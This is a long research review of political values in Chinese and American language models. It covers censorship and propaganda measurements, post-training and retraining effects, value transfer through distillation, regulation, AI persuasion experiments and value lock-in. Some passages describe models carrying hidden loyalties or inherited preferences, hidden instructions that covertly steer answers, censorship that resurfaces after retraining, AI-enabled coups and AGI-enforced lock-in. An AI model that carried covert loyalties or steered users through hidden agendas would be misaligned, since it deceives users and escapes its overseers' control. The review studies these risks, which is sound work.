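| He was a convicted subversive to whom hostile foreigners gave the Nobel Peace Prize. | Accurate, if it includes the key facts | Negative |

The last two answers contain the same basic facts and get the same score on a censorship test, but they give the reader opposite impressions of Liu. The ratings method detects this difference. But its check against Wikipedia, meant to catch confusion between people with similar names, would also flag a fabricated biography. If researchers then leave that answer out of the average, the worst censorship has no effect on the model's score. The two methods are most useful together, with missing ratings reported as a separate result.

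### Propaganda in open answers

A model's answer to a general question can also include a government's position that nobody asked for. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, turned 1,200 news stories into questions without names, dates or places. A story about layoffs at one factory might become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high every question in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and English. GPT-4o then labelled the 7,200 answers.

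| Share of answers labelled | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | 6.83% | 2.42% | 0.08% |
| Chinese propaganda, o3-mini-high | 4.83% | 1.58% | 0.17% |
| Anti-US sentiment, DeepSeek-R1 | 5.00% | 2.42% | 0.42% |
| Anti-US sentiment, o3-mini-high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The anti-US result is much stronger than the propaganda result. In Simplified Chinese, GPT-4o labeled 60 of DeepSeek's answers as anti-US and none of o3-mini-high's. It labeled 82 of DeepSeek's answers and 58 of o3-mini-high's as propaganda. In a small sample, a human annotator rejected a fifth of the propaganda labels on DeepSeek's answers and 13 percent of those on o3-mini-high's. Correcting the totals at those rates gives about 66 and 50, not counting any propaganda that GPT-4o missed.

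Most of the effect of language on propaganda also appears in the American model, o3-mini-high. Its propaganda rate was 4.66 percentage points higher in Simplified Chinese than in English, 69 percent of DeepSeek's 6.75-point increase. Huang and colleagues stress that bias reached subjects such as tourism, but on tourism both models had the same propaganda rate in Simplified Chinese, 8.33 percent. GPT-4o labeled an answer propaganda if it found even a faint trace of any one of five features, such as slogans or selective use of sources. The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, so a replication by a team elsewhere would be valuable.

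Automatic labels are particularly unreliable when propaganda is rare. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that was 91 percent accurate at recognising sanitised Chinese text, and found censorship bias in every model it covered. If 50 of 1,000 answers were censored, a classifier with that accuracy on both censored and uncensored text would correctly flag about 46 answers. It would also flag about 86 of the 950 uncensored answers, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Comparing several models' scores is safer than taking any one score literally.

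The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests how many Chinese Communist Party talking points a model agrees with. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, put that model's agreement at about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI added questions between the two evaluations, so their scores are not comparable.

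CAISI has a stake in the results of its tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue against relying on foreign AI. Still, Kimi's Chinese-language scores are consistent with what academic researchers found in other Chinese models. A larger limitation is that the benchmark covers Chinese party narratives, so it can't show whether an American model repeats the US government's narratives.

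CAISI's later reports on Chinese models focus on other topics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers capability and cost. A July assessment of Kimi K3, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute, examined hacking skills, according to NIST. A former State Department official writing in Just Security calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". He says CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months.

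### Ordinary tasks with political choices in them

A model that gives careful answers about politics might still show a leaning in routine work. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT summarise 1,018 political news reports. They compared each summary with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Gemini's summaries were the closest to the right-leaning coverage, but the differences between models were tiny.

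Researchers told several AI models to vote as United Nations delegates on 5,602 resolutions from 1946 to 2012. Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT all tended to vote against China's position, and the United States ranked 181st of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini. If each model carried its home country's foreign policy, Qwen and DeepSeek should have sided with China, and Gemini with the United States. We can't tell from these old votes how the models would handle current disputes, but the results are evidence against a simple division of models' values by country.

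In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of the "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. They wrote the requests in 17 languages. All eight models chose Russian when asked in Ukrainian and Arabic when asked in Hebrew. The four Chinese models made very similar choices, usually without objecting, while Claude and GPT-5 more often asked which language the user meant. But when GPT-5 chose a language, its choices were closer to the Chinese models' than to other American models'. Gorovaia and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. A model may also choose Russian because it was trained on a lot of Russian text, which would make the choice a poor guide to its politics.

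Political training might affect even a model's technical work. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that politically sensitive words in a programming request raised the rate of severe flaws in a Chinese model's code by up to 50%. This could be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects rather than deliberate sabotage, but a values survey would not reveal it either way.

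### When the questionnaire decides the result

Many studies have found that language models lean left. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (June 2026) tested whether they still do when asked different questions. He gave 66 models the policy questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 elected members. The models clustered to the left of the parliament's centre, and their country of origin had no detectable effect.

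He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini refused so often that he left it out. On the questionnaire, the other eight agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes.

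Some of this apparent centrism was a tendency to vote against any change. Grok voted yes in only three of the 48 referendums and Mistral's model in eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The models may also have remembered the results, most of which had been public for years. GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums, which could reflect recall as easily as political judgment.

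Barmettler therefore gives a reason to be cautious about Haslett and colleagues' result, because a Chinese model whose survey answers match American attitudes might not reflect those attitudes when it screens a job application or summarises a court case.

### Language, refusals and the version under test

Depending on the test, the language of the question can matter more than the model's nationality, or much less. Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost four times as high in Chinese as in English on CAISI's test. In Pan and Xu's study, by contrast, changing the language affected refusals much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked five Chinese models about ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models gave wrong or evasive answers 60 percent of the time in English and 67 percent in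 Mandarin. A reassuring result in English on one test may therefore not hold on another.

Tests of Chinese models need American models as a control, because American models' answers also change with the language of the question. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. If a Chinese model does the same, only the amount by which its shift exceeds that of the American models is evidence of something specific to Chinese developers.

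Refusals can raise or lower a model's bias score, depending on how researchers count them. Suppose a model refuses 36 of 100 political questions, roughly DeepSeek's rate in Pan and Xu's study, and gives a government-friendly answer to 16 of the remaining 64. Its score is 25 percent if refusals are excluded, 16 percent if they stay in the total, and 52 percent if they also count as compliance with the government. Researchers should report refusals separately so that readers can work out all three scores. Refusals affect tests of American models too. Haslett and colleagues had to drop Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with two Chinese models, from their main analysis of the values survey because these models refused some questions every time.

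The result also depends on whether researchers test a company's service or downloaded weights. A service can add filters that block a question or delete an answer, and its owner can change them overnight. A company that runs the weights on its own servers avoids those filters but keeps whatever the model learned in training. The China Media Project (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 in the official app, on Hugging Face's servers and on its own computers, and in all three it found answers that steered users towards official positions. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, cites separate research that found censorship in locally run R1 weights.

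The China Media Project ran a smaller model on its computers because the full R1 was too large. DeepSeek built its small versions of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so some of their behaviour may come from those models. A cleaner test would put the same questions to the official service and to a copy of the full R1 on an independent server. If the service refused 60 percent of them and the independent copy refused 36 percent, the service's filters would probably account for most of the 24-point difference.

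The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers building products on Chinese models struggled to remove such behaviour. People can therefore encounter a Chinese government narrative in a European chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model.

### Whether the findings conflict

Haslett and colleagues and Buyl and colleagues measured different things, so their findings can be compatible even though their titles suggest opposite conclusions. A Chinese model's views on divorce can be closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people, and the same model can still describe a Hong Kong activist less favourably than an American model does. One possible explanation is that the two countries' models converge on a broad moral outlook but give different accounts of facts under political control.

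This reading has decent support. Haslett and colleagues' surveys and Barmettler's questionnaire both found little effect of national origin, and the models' United Nations votes did not follow national lines. Pan and Xu found that the gap in refusals shrank when the questions became less sensitive, as one would expect if censorship affected a model's answers on particular subjects but not the rest of its outlook.

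But the models differ on more than facts. DeepSeek-R1 criticised the United States in answers to questions that named no country, while o3-mini-high never did. Buyl and colleagues found differences in attitudes towards China's leaders and critics, which a model can express without getting any facts wrong. The convergence is also not worldwide, since they found that the Arabic-oriented models Jais and Silma differed sharply from the rest on equality, minority groups and human rights. More accurately, Chinese and American models are similar on private morality but differ on facts that Beijing censors and on attitudes towards governments and their opponents, especially when they answer in Chinese.

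That leaves the most important question for liberal-democratic norms almost untested. Researchers could ask models whether the government of an imaginary country may jail a peaceful critic, close a newspaper or ignore a court, so that no facts about China are at stake. If Chinese models accepted these actions much more often than American ones, their broad political outlook would differ, and convergence would be limited to matters such as divorce and corporal punishment. If they objected as strongly as American models but refused to discuss the same actions in China, that would favour the narrower explanation that they censor particular subjects.

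The other half of the reading would be wrong if current Chinese models, run from downloaded weights, described Tiananmen and Xinjiang in Chinese as completely as American models do. A single evasive answer would not be enough evidence either way, because a model that has learned to withhold a fact sometimes states it correctly on another attempt. Comparing the models' political views with those of Chinese citizens would be harder still, since people who fear punishment may not tell a pollster their opinion of the government.

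## Who decides a model's values and rules of use

A test can show that a model avoids discussing Tiananmen, but it may not show whether the developer, a government or the business that runs the service made it do so.

Values can enter a model at six points, some during training and others afterwards. One of the later points is the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the model reads before the user's first message.

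| Point of entry | Who controls it | Whether a later user can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer selects it from what publishers and governments have put online | Only indirectly, by training an open-weight model further |
| Post-training | The developer and the people it hires to write and rank answers | Yes with open weights, though the result is unreliable |
| Written principles | The developer's management, within the law | No, but a user can retrain open weights towards other principles |
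| Hidden instructions | The developer, and any business that builds a product on the model | The business can change its own; the person typing usually can't |
| Output filters | Whoever runs the service | Yes, by running open weights elsewhere |
| Terms of access | The developer and its government | No for a closed model; a downloaded copy needs no account |

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 under state-mandated constraints, then added filters to the official app that interrupt or overwrite the model's answers. Because outsiders have the model's weights, they can distinguish the effects of its training from those of the filters, which they can't do with a closed model such as Claude.

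### Governments and the training text

A government can influence a model through the text it is trained on, without contacting the developer. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 1.6 percent of its Chinese-language documents, or 3.1 million, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

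Researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 additional training on state media text. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model, but it doesn't measure how far commercial models have shifted, because text added at the end of training may have more influence than the same text mixed into the original trillions of words.

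The supply of such text is also changing in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that outlets under editorial control supplied 39 percent of the state-media pages in English-language web collections in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. These are shares of state media, not of the whole web, and developers discard much of what they collect.

### What post-training adds

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training. They wrote short descriptions of 79 incidents, with blanks for the names of two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second's airspace and the second shoots it down. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably, and then which acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and order. They based their main results on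 the 31 incidents where models usually reversed their choice when the question changed from "more" to "less" justifiably.

The preference scores are in log-odds, where zero means the model is equally likely to choose China or its opponent. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training and +2.91 after it, so its odds of choosing China rose from slightly below even to about 18 to 1.

All three Western models moved against China. Of the other Chinese models, Baichuan and GLM moved towards it, and Yi moved slightly away. Six of the seven therefore moved in the direction one would guess from the developer's home. If each direction were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided, either way, would occur

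2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 16/128 = 12.5 percent

of the time, too often to rule out chance. A test that also counts the size of each shift gives 3.2 percent, but Qwen alone supplies more than a third of the net movement. It was also the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

Even Qwen's preference for China weakened when it first explained its reasoning in a sentence or two. It then chose China in about 31 of 60 answers, although its underlying odds still favored China. The models were all small, and the incidents did not include Taiwan, Tiananmen or Xinjiang. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a model may have a preference before post-training that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal.

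Their figures are consistent with Waight and colleagues' finding. Before any post-training, all seven models were more favourable to China when the incidents were in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. The most likely explanation for both studies' results is that training text gives a model somewhat different leanings in different languages, and post-training can then add a larger leaning. Neither study shows whether Alibaba wanted a model that sided with China or got one as a side effect of teaching Qwen what to refuse.

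### Whether retraining removes it

The American search company Perplexity tried to remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek-R1. According to *R1dacted* (2025), it identified about 300 topics that the model censored, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and retrained the model to answer factually. It named the result R1-1776 and reported that the censorship was gone and the model's reasoning ability was intact.

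*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found the censorship again in a compressed copy of a smaller version of the model. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. The compressed copy refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the full-precision copy discussed freely, so the retraining had apparently suppressed the refusals without erasing them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision copy during development but was serving the compressed one to customers.

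Removing a model's refusals can also leave the opinions in its answers unchanged. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, compared a recent Qwen model with a version that volunteers had altered to stop it refusing. Ko reports that the altered version answered every question about 1989 but still affirmed, in English and in both Traditional and Simplified Chinese, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China.

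Hidden instructions had a much larger effect. On Ko's scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's), four sentences of instructions brought the altered Qwen to at least 0.93 in all three scripts. Ko has a political stake in the subject and tested heavily compressed models, but such a large change suggests that a business can override much of a developer's training of a model, in either direction, without its customers seeing how.

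In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100 percent. The models usually exaggerated the political lean of their training data, so one trained on 70 percent Democratic answers would agree with Democrats more than 70 percent of the time. This exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

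The researchers then tried to undo the lean. Training the model to imitate a roughly balanced set of answers worked from any starting point. Training it to prefer one answer over another worked only when a clear majority of the examples came from the opposing side. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mix of examples. *Value Drifts* (2025) also found that models generally get their values from imitating sample answers and that later preference training rarely changes them.

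Values were also less stable when a later stage of training had reversed them. In one group of tests, some models leaned Republican at first and Democratic after later training. After some training in the opposite direction, these models lost 83 percent of their Democratic answers, compared with 28 percent for models that had leaned Democratic throughout. Perplexity's compressed model may show the same fragility, though compression and contrary training disturb a model in different ways.

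### Whether a student model inherits its teacher's values

Distillation, which followers use to copy ability, can also copy preferences, even through seemingly unrelated data. In the first experiments, summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher that loved a particular animal to paraphrase ordinary sentences. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the student picked up a preference even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal. Reading the training data would therefore not reveal that a preference was being copied.

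The effect is much weaker between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted a transfer when a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student. This happened in 97 percent of runs when teacher and student were copies of the same model, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. Between models of different designs, it happened in 14 percent of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also found transfer between model families weaker and less stable. LoRA, named in the sceptical paper's title, is a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. Tang and colleagues saw transfer in one small model without LoRA, so the method is not the only cause of the effect.

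Liu and colleagues' last experiment is more relevant because it concerns politics rather than animals. Each teacher model leaned towards one side of a divide over party, education or religion. It answered 5,000 questions on common sense, school subjects or arithmetic, none of which asked for an opinion. Student models trained on those answers moved towards their teacher's side in every combination, including students from other model families.

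A Chinese model trained on Claude's answers could therefore pick up some of Claude's leanings, which might help explain why Chinese and American models are so alike on private morality. Nobody has tested this on those models.

Chinese models may also influence American ones. Ko asked Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company Nvidia, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The probability that it answered yes was 91 percent in Simplified characters and 6 percent in Traditional ones. Nvidia's documentation lists post-training data generated with Chinese models, but ordinary web text could also explain the result. In the 740,000 documents that Ko examined, text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified characters as in Traditional ones.

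### The rules developers have to follow

China regulates both what models are trained on and what they say. Article 4 of its 2023 measures on generative AI, quoted by Pan and Xu, requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from producing content "harming the nation's image". The Cyberspace Administration of China registered 238 services in 2024. It also audits models to check that they answer politically sensitive questions appropriately. After a campaign in 2025, it announced that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources of training data and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking sensitive content.

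A technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, set out how to test a model before release. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on one list and no more than 5 percent of those on another, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. To pass, a model therefore has to answer some political questions in ways the assessors accept, rather than refuse them all. This fits the China Media Project's finding that an updated R1 relied more on official-sounding phrases.

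In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and truthful about facts. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing a model's hidden instructions, specifications or evaluations. They can still sell any model to the public, and the constitutional protection of speech would make a general rule like China's very hard to defend in court. But federal contracts are valuable, and the government that signs them also judges whether the models are neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so suppliers have a clearer warning about that kind of bias than about others.

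The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to fundamental rights. The Act does not prescribe political views. The published summary gives outsiders a broad description of the training text, but it won't show how a model came to favour one country in a dispute.

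Within these laws, companies write their own principles. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules first, then a business customer's instructions, then the user's. The model must "never attempt to steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic". However, the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it.

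Drexel thinks such documents reflect a real difference in culture between American and Chinese developers but are "often only window dressing". Critics can still use them to compare a model's behaviour with what the company promised. But the company can rewrite the promise, and the document itself gives users no right to a remedy if they catch a violation.

### Liberal answers without accountable control

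A model might defend free speech in every conversation while its owner closed a newspaper's account without giving a reason. The model would still score high on a values test. Judging how a system is governed requires knowing who can inspect it, who can appeal, who can be cut off and who can replace those in charge.

Outsiders can sometimes inspect a censored open-weight model more closely than a frank closed one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports internal patterns in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that correspond to agreement with the Chinese government. Researchers used 30 questions to test whether changing these patterns changed the models' answers. This work is a partial exception to the rule that researchers can't read a model's values from its weights. Outsiders can't attempt it on ChatGPT or Claude unless the company gives them access. Even with the weights,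 researchers can't tell who asked for a behaviour or why.

People who object to a model's answer can complain to the company, which then judges its own decision, but they rarely have anyone else to appeal to. European law gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, such as those about credit or employment, but this would not help someone who thinks a chatbot has misdescribed a massacre. In China, as Pan and Xu explain, the state penalises companies and leaves them to work out what to block. A user who objects to a refusal may therefore find no official who ordered it.

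A company that runs a closed service can cut off anyone, as Anthropic showed when it excluded Chinese-owned companies and suspended Claude Fable 5. People who run a downloaded model don't face this risk until they need the next version.

Replacing the people in charge is hardest of all. American voters can replace the government that regulates a company but not the company's directors. Chinese citizens cannot vote out the leaders the regulator answers to. Even a board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be able to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days after staff and investors objected. In the same year, Anthropic set up a trust to choose a majority of the company's directors over time. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so the arrangement gives a say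 to people other than investors, though not to the public.

Open weights improve the first and third of these safeguards by reducing the developer's control for every user, including one who wants to remove protections against abuse.

### Whose dominance is the danger

Drexel fears that Chinese systems will spread the norms of a government that monitors its citizens and suppresses dissent. He expects a world "awash in cheap, authoritarian AI" unless the United States develops a clearer idea of what democratic AI should do, and he proposes a presidential council or congressional commission to work it out. His premise is well supported, since China mandates political content and the resulting models carry it in their weights.

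He also sees dangers in American AI. He argues that it may already be weakening democracy through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation, and that American companies helped build China's surveillance systems. He also points out that American engineers designed the internet on libertarian principles and that China turned it into a tool of control. This example gives reason to doubt part of his fear, because other countries can alter Chinese models too. The experience with retraining suggests that they will often succeed only partly, and many won't try.

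The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, considers the fear of China itself dangerous because companies use it to resist regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg brought notes to a congressional hearing that included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, twelve former security officials argued similarly against competition bills, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to technology companies. Meanwhile, China was tightening its data protection law and taking action against Alibaba and Tencent.

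These examples show that the argument serves its sponsors' interests, not that it is false. They also predate ChatGPT's widespread use. AI Now's point is strongest where the two aims don't conflict, as with a privacy law that would limit what both TikTok and Facebook could do with Americans' data.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could help one person or a small group seize power. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. AI systems that replaced them might be trained to be loyal to one person, openly or in secret. A small group might also keep the most capable systems for itself. The paper recommends that developers forbid their models to assist in coups, that outside auditors check for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems.

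No such coup has occurred, so the case rests on reasoning about incentives. The distillation experiments make hidden loyalties more plausible because they show that preferences can pass between models through data that looks harmless. Anthropic responded to this risk by instructing its models to refuse even Anthropic, but whoever controls post-training could remove that instruction from a private copy. Drexel worries mostly about what a model tells people and Forethought about whom it obeys, but a country could have both problems at once.

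China's government gives a different account in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The initiative calls on states to respect each other's sovereignty and not to use AI to manipulate foreign opinion or form exclusive groups that hold others back. On this view, the rule on socialist values is a domestic matter, and the danger is that a few countries will monopolise the technology. Chinese open-weight releases give this view some support because they have put capable models within reach of poorer countries.

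A domestic rule, however, may also affect users in other countries. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), limits that a state induces can reappear wherever the model runs, even if the state never reaches foreign users directly. The study varied the political details of otherwise identical requests and found that refusals followed politically sensitive distinctions, but it did not show that regulation caused them. If Chinese rules did cause the refusals, those rules affect foreign users, which is hard to reconcile with non-interference.

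Some critics outside both countries reject the choice between them. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the BRICS summit in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. In *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism?* (2018), the Guatemalan lawyer Renata Ávila Pinto objected to dominant powers imposing their rules, languages and beliefs on people who never consented.

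Ko's test of Nemotron suggests that a reader in Taiwan who gave up Qwen for an American model could still get Beijing's position by asking in Simplified characters. Nvidia says it tested the model for unwanted bias only in English. Taiwan's voters have no say over Nvidia or the Cyberspace Administration of China. A few sentences of hidden instructions might correct the answer, but the reader would have to run the model or persuade whoever does to add them.

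## Whether a dominant system's values would spread and last

A system's values spread only if its answers change what people think or do. A reader in Taiwan who gets Beijing's position from a chatbot, for example, may not believe it. For the values to last, the change must persist through new models and new governments, and after people have had time to reconsider.

### What a conversation does to an opinion

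In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI changes people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do in a short text conversation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. They then messaged a persuader for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again.

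The AI models moved opinion about 14 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it about 8 points, and just under 10 after practising against the AI that had beaten them. Ordinary online workers moved it about 5. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

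The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A dominant system could therefore spread false claims about as easily as true ones.

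In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, people persuaded by AI had given Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group, and those persuaded by professional fundraisers had given 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

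One conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, but people may use an assistant for years. If ten conversations on a subject each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, the total would be 19 points if the effects added up in full, but only 1.9 if each conversation just renewed the effect of the last. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether the effects accumulate as a question for future research.

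The researchers had also told the AI models to persuade people, whereas most people ask an assistant for help with something else. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work suggesting that ordinary political conversations with chatbots can shift views too. But unlike a policy opinion, the norm that a defeated government leaves office depends on what officials, judges and soldiers expect of one another, so an experiment on strangers' private opinions can't show whether an AI system would weaken it.

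The relevance of these experiments to dominance depends mainly on who controls the arguments. If rival assistants argue opposite sides, some of their influence may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for, so it could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to them. That power would be greatest where customers had no other supplier. A supplier can also affect behaviour without changing anyone's mind. If the only good assistant in a country refused to help people write complaints about officials, fewer people might complain, and an opinion survey would not detect the change.

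### Whether AI makes people think alike

A dominant system could also spread its values by narrowing the range of ideas people encounter. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning by converting each one into a list of numbers and calculating the lists' cosine similarity, which is at most 1.

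When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so its answers were about as close to an American model's as to a Chinese one's. On requests like these, users who switch suppliers may get little extra variety, and the range of ideas could narrow even if no single system dominated.

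Researchers disagree about how much AI models' answers have narrowed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such pairs have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs had similarity scores above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the share was 61 percent even with a setting meant to increase variety. An effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison implied.

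Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 80 percent of the models' metaphors for time included a river, but people have used that comparison since ancient Greece. The researchers tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Rewording the request reduced the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but it did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

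Both studies measure what models write, not what users come to believe. A better test would track people from before they started using an assistant and check whether their views on subjects such as press freedom moved towards the model's more than those of similar people who never used one. Belarus and Cuba, where Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has about half of chatbot use, would be interesting places to try this. But their governments already restrict the press, so researchers would have to measure changes over time rather than just compare those countries with freer ones.

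### The argument for value lock-in

Since opinions can fade within a year, a system would probably have to keep renewing its influence. The argument for lock-in is that AI could do this. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, builds on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. These three say that global value lock-in happens when powerful actors could have adopted many different values before some moment, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. A society could keep changing within that set and still count as locked in.

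Their main mechanism uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. A power that dominated the world and wanted to make a constitution permanent could train an AGI with the goal of enforcing it, and give that AGI authority over soldiers and police that are AI systems or robots. It could store copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. The constitution's first interpreter would therefore always be available, whereas human officials die and their successors reinterpret the rules.

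MacAskill describes several other mechanisms, and they differ in how much power they require.

| Mechanism | What would keep values fixed | Power required |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution enforced by AI | An AGI that its rulers can check against a stored original | Control of one state, or a singleton for the whole world |
| Treaty enforced by AI | Soldiers and police in each country that are loyal to the treaty | Two or more states that can verify each other's AI |
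| Rulers who never die | Digital copies of a person, or an end to ageing | Lasting control of a state |
| Designed successors | New AI systems, and perhaps children, with preferences chosen in advance | Control over their design, but no dictatorship |
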